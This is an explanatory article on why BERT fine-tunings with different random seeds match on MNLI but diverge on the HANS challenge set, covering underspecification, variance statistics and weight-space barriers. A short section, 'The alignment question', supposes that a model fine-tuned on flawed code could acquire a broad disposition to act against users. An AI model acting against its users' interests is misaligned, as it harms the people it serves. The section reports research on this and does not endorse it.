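# Seed-dependent out-of-distribution generalization in fine-tuned language models

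## What varies between training runs, and why equal accuracy can hide it

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of numerical weights, which developers train to predict text. Training involves chance at several points, and a number called the random seed fixes most of those chance outcomes in advance. When researchers fine-tune the same model twice on the same data with different seeds, the two copies usually score about the same on ordinary test questions but can behave quite differently on questions unlike the training data. This is called seed-dependent out-of-distribution generalization. It matters to anyone who compares training methods, since one run may be lucky, and to anyone who wants to predict a model's behavior in untested situations.

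Most language models are trained in at least two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining teaches the network from a huge body of general text and takes far more computation. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Much of the early research on seeds used BERT, a Google model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by training it to recover masked words. Fine-tuning it for any of their test tasks took at most an hour on a single Google AI chip. Each stage has its own seed, but "seed" alone usually means the fine-tuning seed.

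### What a seed controls

A computer generates random numbers with a deterministic formula, and the seed is the formula's starting value, so the same seed gives the same sequence of random choices.

Some of those choices set the starting values of new weights. A pretrained BERT can fill gaps in a text, but it has no output for labels such as "true" or "false". Fine-tuning for such a task adds a small layer, the classifier head, whose weights start at random values. The head has one row of weights per label and one column for each of the 768 numbers in which BERT summarizes its input. With three labels, it has 2,304 weights, compared with 110 million pretrained ones. Every correction that reaches the pretrained weights still passes through the head, so its starting values affect the direction in which the pretrained weights first move.

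Developers of larger models often use LoRA, a method that freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a low-rank addition to it, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains the usual starting point, in which $B$ is zero and $A$ is random. The product $BA$ is then zero, so every seed starts from the same pretrained model. (If both matrices were zero, their gradients would be zero too, and neither matrix would ever change.) If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix and $\eta$ is the step size, the first step of plain gradient descent changes the layer by $-\eta\,G A^{\top} A$. The random matrix $A$ thus determines which directions the first step can use, so models with different seeds diverge at that step.

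The seed also sets the data order. Training processes the examples in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 and three passes over the data, which for a dataset of 390,000 examples means about 12,000 adjustments per pass. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one. If a recipe uses dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal outputs to zero at each step to limit overfitting, the seed also determines those selections, called dropout masks.

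Studies differ in which of these sources they vary, and a single seed often controls several. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used one seed for both the classifier head and the data order, so a difference between two runs cannot be attributed to either source alone.

### What a seed does not control

*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) states that results are repeatable "provided other environmental factors are all the same", but on modern hardware these factors often differ between runs.

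The variation starts with rounding. Computers store real numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split large sums across thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how different GPU models divide this work differently. Even on one chip, some fast operations combine their partial sums in no fixed order.

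No seed controls this nondeterminism. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, point out that users of cuDNN, a widely used library of low-level GPU operations, can only switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15%. *EigenAI* (2026), which concerns running models rather than training them, reports that the deterministic settings in the two main software frameworks cover only some operations.

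In small networks trained from scratch, such minute errors do affect the final model. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight of an image classifier by the smallest amount the number format allows, and got nearly as much variation in the final models as from all the other sources of randomness combined. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compared repeated training with fixed seeds and with varying seeds, also on image classifiers. The standard deviation of test accuracy with fixed seeds was 74% of that with varying seeds. That is about 55% in terms of variance, so the paper's claim that GPU noise "dominates" looks a bit strong. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and usually moves them much less, so these figures may not carry over to language models. They do show that runs with the same seed can differ. Unless researchers also repeat some seeds, what they report as the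 effect of the seed includes hardware noise.

### Equal accuracy and underspecification

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) distinguishes in-distribution generalization, which is performance on new examples from the training distribution, from out-of-distribution generalization, which is performance on examples from a different distribution. Standard test sets come from the same source as the training set, so they measure only in-distribution accuracy.

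Even there, runs with equal scores can disagree on individual questions. Two runs that each get 60% of the questions right may both be right on as few as 20% of the questions. In general, two runs with accuracy $a$ must both be right on at least $2a - 1$ of the test. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured the overlap for RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds per task. On a set of yes/no reading questions, the accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points around a mean of 85%, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. They report a more dramatic result on a paraphrase task, with a mean accuracy of 90% but both runs of a pair right on only 52% of items. Those figures can't both be correct, because a mean accuracy of 90% requires an overlap of at least 80%.

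In-distribution accuracy thus puts a ceiling on in-distribution disagreement. It puts none on disagreement elsewhere, and the reason has a name. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good performance on held-out data from the training distribution. In symbols, let $L_P(\theta)$ be the average loss (the penalty for wrong answers) of a model with weights $\theta$ on the training distribution $P$, and collect all the weight settings that come within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable loss:

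$$\Theta_\varepsilon = \{\theta : L_P(\theta) \le L_{\min} + \varepsilon\}$$

A successful run with seed $s$ ends at one member of this set, $\theta_s$. The training objective does not include the loss on any other distribution $Q$, so two members of the set can differ on $Q$ by any amount, except to the extent that inputs from $Q$ also occur under $P$.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with a $D$ of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with a $D$ of 2. But under the standard equations, the 10-day disease peaks with about 30% of the population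 infected at once, and the 2-day disease with about 5%. In their simulations, the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure determined the forecast.

Some out-of-distribution failures have a different cause. When a shortcut lowers the loss on the training data, every good model uses it and they all fail together, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. Spread between seeds points to underspecification instead. But even a badly underspecified task can show no spread if the training procedure leads every seed to the same solution.

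Few published comparisons could detect such spread. Fine-tuning large models is expensive, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases in language models, describes comparisons over several seeds as rare. The usual error bar doesn't include this spread either, since it reflects only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a LoRA recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the variation from training was roughly twice as large as that error bar.

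### A worked example: word overlap in natural language inference

In natural language inference, a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, the premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me." The standard training set, MNLI, contains 392,702 such pairs from several genres of English.

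One crude rule is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, call this the lexical overlap heuristic. A heuristic here is a simple rule that fits most training examples but is not the intended one. They counted the MNLI training examples that support and contradict this rule and two narrower versions of it.

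| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Examples for | Examples against | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | 1,274 | 72 | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
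| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The heuristics are nested, so the counts in each row include those in the rows below it. The overlap rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. Of the 261 examples that contradict it, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis ("I don't care" → "I care"). A model can handle those by adding a second crude rule, about negation, and keeping the overlap rule. That leaves 128 examples as stronger evidence against the overlap rule, or about one in 3,000 training examples.

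The test set is hardly better at exposing the rule. Researchers test on MNLI's development set, which has 9,815 examples. If contrary cases are as rare there as in the training set, it contains six or seven of them, and a model that gets them all wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test which rule a model follows. It is a challenge set, a test in which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model can't rely on noticing that a sentence like "The book read the student" is odd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and chance accuracy is 50%.

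The overlap rule and a syntactic rule give different answers on the swapped pair in the top row of the table. "The doctors visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctors", so the overlap rule gives "entailment". The syntactic rule checks which noun is the subject and which is the object, and correctly gives "non-entailment". On many other pairs, both rules give the correct answer. For example, both give "entailment" for "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". A model can also answer the swapped pair correctly without having learned the intended rule. The constituent heuristic doesn't apply to that pair, because the hypothesis is not a unit of the premise, so a model that relies on that heuristic could pass this test and fail on the sentence about the sleeping actor.

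The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned in 2019 scored about 84% on MNLI and 0% on swapped pairs. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The same network can evidently learn either solution with about the same MNLI accuracy. Accuracy on swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66% over the 100 runs in *BERTs of a feather*, so fine-tuning BERT on MNLI does not always produce 0%. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 BERT models and found a rank correlation of 0.07 between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy. Some of that weakness is expected because the MNLI scores all lie within about a point of each other, but choosing the run with the best test score is still a poor way to find the one that generalizes best.

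### The alignment question

The same ambiguity could matter much more in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model on code with concealed security flaws. The model could fit this data by learning only to write flawed code, or by learning a broad disposition to act against the user's interests, which would also appear in conversations about medicine or money that the training data never touch. Researchers have seen broad effects of this sort and call them emergent misalignment. If the training loss barely separates the narrow habit from the broad disposition, the seed may determine which one a given copy learns, and tests on more coding questions would not reveal which it was. Training may also favor one so strongly that every seed produces the same result. We can't tell whether the seed matters here from the underspecification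 argument or from a single fine-tuned copy.

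## One hundred fine-tunings of BERT and the statistics of their spread

Measuring the effect of the seed requires fine-tuning the same model many times. In 2019, for *BERTs of a feather*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, on MNLI. Each run started from the same pretrained model and made three passes over the training data using Google's published code. The runs differed in the starting weights of the classifier head and in the data order. They tested every copy on MNLI's development set and on HANS.

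Earlier studies had found large differences between runs, but in small networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen list three from 2018. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All 50 scored above 99% on the ordinary test set, but their accuracy on the most variable set of unfamiliar inputs ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni trained 5,000 recurrent networks to apply lookup tables, and only a few could combine the tables in new ways. McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 100 networks of each of six types on data that fit two rules equally well. Only some types learned the same rule in every run.

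In each of these studies, the researchers deliberately left certain kinds of examples out of the training data. Nobody designed MNLI to be ambiguous, and it even contains a few hundred examples that contradict the overlap rule, so it was unclear whether runs would still diverge on it.

### Agreement on MNLI

On MNLI's development set, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs chose the same label for 93.1% of the examples. The runs were all right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all wrong on 526, some of which are arguably mislabeled. They split exactly in half on only eight examples.

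*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) discusses an earlier finding that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each makes a mistake. The BERT copies make mistakes on about 16% of the examples but disagree on only 7%, so they share most of their mistakes. Likely reasons are their common pretrained weights and the mislabeled examples.

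### Where the runs differ on HANS

The HANS pairs fall into six categories, according to which of three heuristics they test and whether that heuristic succeeds or fails. Every run scored at least 93% in each category where the heuristic succeeds. Where the heuristic fails, the runs scored between 1% and 14% on the subsequence pairs and between 3% and 24% on the constituent pairs. Accuracy varied much more on the lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic fails, from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

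The table lists results for all five templates in the variable category, followed by the three most variable templates from the other two failing categories. The correct answer is always "non-entailment".

| Template | Example | Range over 100 runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0–66% | 19% | 17 points |
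| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4–76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9–67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12–72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0–4% | 1% | 1 point |
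| Clause after "unless" or "if" (constituent) | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 14–70% | 41% | 12 points |
| Clause after a verb such as "said" (constituent) | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 2–42% | 17% | 8 points |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject (subsequence) | The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 0–35% | 12% | 7 points |

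McCoy, Min and Linzen describe performance on the other five categories as reasonably consistent. That is fair for the category averages, but the table shows that some individual templates in those categories also vary a lot. The "unless" template varies almost as much as those in the category they singled out.

None of the runs learned the intended rule well. The best run on swapped pairs scored 66% and the best on the whole category scored 55%, where guessing would score 50%. In the earlier HANS study by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, crowd workers got 77% of the non-entailment pairs right. The runs range from almost always following the overlap heuristic to giving a mixture of right and wrong answers.

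The published figures also show that a run's scores on the different templates rise and fall together. The category score is the average of five template scores. If these varied independently across runs, their average would have a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{17^2+18^2+14^2+15^2+1^2}}{5} \approx 6.4 \text{ points.}$$

If scores on the five templates were perfectly correlated across runs, the standard deviation of their average would be (17 + 18 + 14 + 15 + 1)/5 = 13 points. The observed value is 12, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between templates (between 0.7 and 0.9, allowing for rounding). A run that does well on swapped pairs therefore tends to do well on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, so the difference between runs extends beyond how they handle one sentence pattern.

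### How much spread chance would produce

Even if all the runs were equally good, their scores would vary somewhat by chance, because each run answers a limited number of questions. A short calculation gives the expected size of this spread.

Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run answers pair $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Accuracy on $n$ pairs is the average of the $C_i$, and its variance over runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)\Big].$$

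Suppose all pairs are equally difficult, so that a randomly chosen run gets each one right with probability $p$. Then every $\mathrm{Var}(C_i)$ equals $p(1-p)$. Let $r$ be the average correlation between the answers to two different pairs, so that the average covariance is $r\,p(1-p)$. The first sum has $n$ terms and the second has $n(n-1)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\,r\big].$$

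For swapped pairs, $p = 0.19$ and $n = 1{,}000$. If a run's errors were independent, $r$ would be 0 and the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.81/1000}$, or 1.2 points. The 100 runs would all fall between about 16% and 22%. The observed standard deviation is 17 points, so the variance is almost 190 times what independent errors would produce. Solving for $r$ gives about 0.19, which matches the mean accuracy only by coincidence.

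A correlation of 0.19 greatly widens the spread because the formula multiplies it by 999. Even a correlation of 0.01 would more than triple the standard deviation compared with no correlation. The runs are spread as widely on these 1,000 pairs as they would be on a test of about five independent questions. They are still far from all-or-nothing behavior. If each run got either every swapped pair right or every one wrong, $r$ would be 1 and the standard deviation would be 39 points.

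The pairs surely differ in difficulty, since their nouns and verbs differ, but this strengthens the case that the observed spread isn't due to chance. If pair $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is $p(1-p)$ minus the variance of the $p_i$, so independent errors would produce even less than 1.2 points of spread. Allowing for unequal difficulty does change the estimate of $r$.

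### Correlated answers on challenge sets

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) measured both parts of the variance directly, without assuming equal difficulty, in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. They fine-tuned several models with ten seeds each on MNLI combined with SNLI, an older inference dataset, and estimated how much of the variance came from independent changes in single answers and how much from answers that changed together.

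| BERT-base, ten seeds | Standard deviation of accuracy | Part from independent errors | Part from correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 0.24 points | 0.18 points | 0.16 points |
| HANS | 1.51 points | 0.10 points | 1.51 points |

The parts combine by adding their squares, so independent errors account for more than half of the variance on MNLI and less than 1% on HANS. The 100 runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen fit the MNLI row well. If accuracies follow a normal curve, 100 of them typically span about five standard deviations, so their span of 1.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.24.

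The spread in the overall HANS score is small next to the 17 points for swapped pairs because the score averages all six categories. A standard deviation of 12 points in one category adds only 2 points to the overall spread. Reporting only the overall score therefore hides most of the variation.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues trace the correlation to the way HANS was built. When they plotted the correlation between every two examples, the highly correlated ones formed blocks that matched the templates. The single pair they highlight is weaker evidence. Its covariance of 0.278 is the highest possible with ten runs, and means that five runs got both examples right and the other five got both wrong. But HANS contains about 450 million pairs, and with so few runs, many would match perfectly by chance.

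They conclude that correlation between examples is the main source of the instability, and they recommend more varied test sets. The statistics are right, but they are compatible with real differences between the runs. A heuristic affects many answers at once, so runs that rely on it to different degrees will produce this sort of correlation. Jordan proves that, in general, the variance of a model's true accuracy on a distribution equals the average covariance between two examples drawn from it. The correlated part of the variance is therefore a real difference between runs, at least on the sentences that the HANS templates can generate.

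The runs may not differ as much on English in general. A thousand pairs from one template test nearly the same thing with different nouns and verbs, and it rarely comes up in ordinary text. More varied test sets would help show how far the difference extends. The correlation of about 0.8 between templates is some evidence that it extends beyond one pattern.

The spread could also be an artifact of when training stops. Zhou, Nie and colleagues tested their models every 500 steps and found that accuracy on HANS fluctuated throughout training while accuracy on MNLI stayed smooth. Two runs could therefore differ at the end just because they stopped at different points in their fluctuations. To check whether better selection would help, they chose each run's best checkpoint using 80% of HANS and tested it on the other 20%. Compared with choosing the checkpoint on MNLI, this raised mean accuracy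 from 61.6% to 64.3% but reduced the standard deviation only from 1.57 to 1.51 points. The stopping point therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the spread.

Larger models also varied between runs. BERT-large, which has three times as many weights as BERT-base, had a higher mean accuracy on HANS, 72.4%, and a slightly larger standard deviation, 1.8 points. RoBERTa-large averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. On a test of numerical reasoning, RoBERTa-large was much more accurate than BERT-base (61% against 39%) but more variable (5.3 points against 3.8). A model can also vary little and generalize poorly. ESIM, an older network without BERT-style pretraining, had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points on HANS, but its mean accuracy was 49.9%, about what a model would get by always answering "entailment".

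### Luck and real differences on ordinary test sets

On ordinary test sets, chance plays a much larger part. Jordan derived an estimate of the real variance between runs by subtracting the part that independent errors would produce:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i)\Big)$$

The estimate uses each example's error rate across runs, so it doesn't assume that all examples are equally difficult, but it requires many runs to measure those rates. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a dataset for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and tested them on 1,725 pairs.

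For BERT-base, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. About 93% of the variance between runs was therefore noise from the limited test set. Choosing seeds by validation accuracy therefore helped very little, as the top 15% beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. For BERT-large, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variance was real.

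The same correction removes at most half a percent of the variance on the swapped pairs in HANS, leaving the standard deviation at 17 points. BERT-base runs can therefore perform almost identically on the distribution they were trained for and still differ clearly on other data.

Jordan found a milder version of this contrast in 1,000 image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on the standard validation set, 0.257 points on a set of sketches, and about 0.18 points on each of two other sets of unusual images. These spreads are tiny compared with those on HANS, but the variance on sketches was more than 50 times the variance on the validation set. Underspecification would produce this pattern, but the measurements don't establish that it did, and Jordan describes the cause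 as unknown.

### Failed runs

The real variance of BERT-large on MRPC is large because its training sometimes goes wrong. Devlin and colleagues had already noticed this on small datasets, so they fine-tuned several times and kept the best run.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, investigated why some fine-tuning runs fail. They count a run as failed if its final accuracy is no better than it would be if the model always gave the most common answer. In failed runs on RTE, a small two-label inference dataset, the training loss stayed near $\ln 2$, the loss of a model that gives both labels equal probability. The gradients were large enough in the top layers but almost vanished in the bottom ones, so most of the network stopped learning.

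Part of the problem was a detail of Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, which start at zero and are unreliable at first. Its standard form corrects for this by multiplying the step size at step $t$ by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}},$$

where $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ are the usual settings. The factor is 0.32 at the first step, falls to about 0.15 around the tenth, and then climbs slowly toward 1. The original BERT recipe left it out, so early steps were between about 3 and 6.6 times as large as in standard Adam.

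Many researchers had blamed failed runs on small datasets. Mosbach and colleagues tested this by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples. With three passes over the reduced data, many more runs failed. When they trained on the reduced data for as many steps as on the full data, the failures almost disappeared, which suggests that the number of steps matters more than the number of examples. They recommended restoring the correction and training for 20 passes. Over 25 seeds, this reduced the standard deviation from 25.6 points to 1.8 on a grammaticality task and from 3.9 to 0.8 on MRPC.

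Failed runs can't explain the results on HANS. All 100 of McCoy, Min and Linzen's runs scored at least 83.6% on a three-label task, where guessing would give about a third. The runs also used BERT-base, on which Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability. A failed run is easy to spot from its training loss or ordinary test score, but only testing on swapped pairs distinguishes a run that scores 0% on them from one that scores 66%.

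Mosbach and colleagues also argue that successful runs with nearly the same training loss differ in how well they generalize, even on ordinary development data. Their evidence is less convincing here, because they didn't separate real differences from test-set noise. The MRPC development set has only about 400 pairs. Scaling Jordan's BERT-base result to that size gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from noise alone. The comparison is rough, because Mosbach and colleagues used BERT-large and measured F1 rather than accuracy, but the remaining 0.8 points on MRPC could easily be mostly noise.

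They found that a barrier of high loss separates failed runs from successful ones in weight space. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that their successful runs had also settled in different local minima. Later researchers tested this idea on the same 100 models.

### Could a shifted threshold look like a different heuristic?

The spread on HANS is real, but it may come from differences in how strongly the runs favor the label "entailment" rather than in the rules they learned. A classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score, so two runs could represent a sentence's syntax equally well and still give different answers. The run that tends to score "entailment" lower would do better on every template where the overlap heuristic fails, which would also explain why scores on those templates rise and fall together.

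With a shift of this kind, the run that predicts entailment less often should also reject more pairs that really are entailed. Yet accuracy on lexical overlap pairs with the correct answer "entailment" stayed between 93% and 98% across the runs, possibly because most of those templates are so easy that a moderate shift wouldn't affect them.

The conjunction templates allow a fairer comparison because their entailed pairs are harder. For example, "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" entails "The secretaries saw the actors". Accuracy on the entailed pairs ranged from 72% to 92%, with a mean of 83% and a standard deviation of 5 points. On the matching non-entailed pairs, the mean was 45% and the standard deviation was 15 points.

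A standard model from signal detection theory can test whether the runs differ only in the threshold above which they answer "entailment". It assumes that the entailment scores of entailed and non-entailed pairs follow two normal curves of equal width. The mean accuracies put the centers of the curves 0.83 standard deviations apart. The best run on the non-entailed pairs got 72% of them right, and the model predicts that such a run would get only about 60% of the entailed pairs right, but no run scored below 72% on those. The model also predicts a standard deviation of about 10 points on the entailed pairs, twice the observed value. If the model's assumptions are roughly right, a shifted threshold could account for part of the spread on this template but probably not all of it.

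"The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", and every run classified at least 99% of such passive pairs correctly. The hypothesis reverses the order of the two nouns, as it does in a swapped pair. A run that had learned only to reject reversed nouns would reject both kinds of pair, yet the runs that rejected up to 66% of swapped pairs still accepted almost all of these. They must have used some information about the form of the sentence, but they lacked full knowledge of the passive, because they also accepted nearly all the passive pairs that are not entailed.

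Lower accuracy on entailed pairs wouldn't prove that the threshold had shifted. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes a training method that greatly improved accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs but reduced it on entailed lexical overlap pairs. A shifted threshold would have this effect, but so would reduced reliance on the overlap heuristic, which is the explanation the paper suggests. A model that uses the heuristic gets entailed pairs right without processing their meaning, so its accuracy on them can fall when it stops using the heuristic.

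Some errors on HANS may also have causes other than the heuristic. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) tested models fine-tuned on MNLI on non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. The models got 93.6% right on pairs from MNLI and 56.2% on pairs from HANS. The paper points out that HANS requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "Probably", so some errors may reflect unfamiliar grammar. This explanation applies less to swapped pairs, which are plain active sentences.

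A last worry is that MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so researchers count both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "non-entailment". Suppose the correct answer is "non-entailment", and a run gives "entailment" a probability of 40% and the other two labels 30% each. The run is marked wrong because "entailment" is its most probable label, even though it assigns 60% to non-entailment. A run that put the same 60% on "neutral" would be marked correct. In their original study, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tried adding the two probabilities together, and the results hardly changed because the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability. Training with merged labels also made little difference. They did these checks on their original models, not on the 100 later runs, but nothing suggests that the later runs were much less confident.

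A more direct test of the threshold explanation would measure how often each run gives a randomly chosen entailed pair a higher entailment score than a randomly chosen non-entailed pair. This figure doesn't depend on the threshold. If it were about the same in all 100 runs, the runs would differ mainly in their thresholds, but if it varied as widely as accuracy does, they would differ in what they had learned about syntax. McCoy, Min and Linzen published the weights of all 100 models, so anyone can run this test.

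## Weight-space evidence on whether runs reach separate solutions

McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that their 100 BERT runs diverged on HANS because the training loss on MNLI has many local minima that attract training about equally but generalize differently. A local minimum is a setting of the weights from which every small change raises the loss. Researchers cannot map the loss over all 110 million dimensions of the weight space, but they can easily measure it along a straight line between two trained models.

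### Barriers between trained models

Linear interpolation blends two models weight by weight. If their weights are $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the blend at position $\alpha$ is

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight is the average of its two values. Researchers test the blend without training it any further. If the loss doesn't rise appreciably anywhere along the line, the two models are linearly connected. A basin is a region of weight space whose models are all connected in this way. The usual measure of a rise is the barrier height, the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses of the two models:

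$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha)-\big((1-\alpha)L(\theta_A)+\alpha L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

This can understate a rise if the loss dips first on the way out from each model. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\beta\le\gamma\le 1}\mathrm{BH}(\theta_\beta,\theta_\gamma)$$

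The numbers in this example are made up.

| Position $\alpha$ | 0 (model A) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (model B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the blend | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Straight line from A to B | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.07 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0 |

The barrier height is 0.10. On the stretch from 0.25 to 0.75, the losses at the ends are 0.34 and 0.36, so the straight line between them is at 0.35 in the middle, and the loss there is 0.17 higher. No other stretch between these points gives a larger value, so the convexity gap is 0.17.

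Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Averaging their weights would then mix unrelated neurons, which could produce a barrier. Juneja and colleagues ran a published alignment method on their models to look for such reorderings, and it left every neuron in place. The method may have missed some reorderings, but they are unlikely between runs that start from the same pretrained weights.

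A barrier also rules out the simplest version of the idea that runs differ only in their threshold for answering "entailment". If two runs differed only in the classifier head, the blend's label scores would be a weighted average of the two runs' scores. The standard training loss is convex in those scores, so the blend's loss could not exceed the weighted average of the two losses. Two models with a barrier between them must therefore differ in the layers below the head.

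### Clusters on three tasks

In 2020, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found evidence that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in one basin. Juneja and colleagues tested text classifiers, starting with the 100 MNLI models. They took the five best and five worst on the lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic fails. Models within each group were linearly connected to each other. Lines from one group to the other tended to cross a barrier in the ordinary MNLI validation loss, so the split appears even in a loss computed without HANS examples.

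They then computed the convexity gap for every pair of models, using 512 validation examples and steps of 0.1 along each line. Spectral clustering, which splits a network where its links are weakest, divided the models into two groups. They repeated the analysis for two other tasks. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and its challenge set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with rearranged words. The CoLA task is to decide whether a sentence is acceptable English. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. CoLA's out-of-distribution set takes sentences from different linguistics papers.

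| Task | Models in larger and smaller cluster | Mean on ordinary validation data (larger, smaller) | Mean on out-of-distribution data (larger, smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 88, 12 | accuracy 84.4%, 83.9% | accuracy 30.1%, 9.6% |
| QQP | 100 in total | F1 0.879, 0.872 | F1 0.436, 0.424 |
| CoLA | 47, 1 | correlation 0.601, 0.600 | correlation 0.537, 0.576 |

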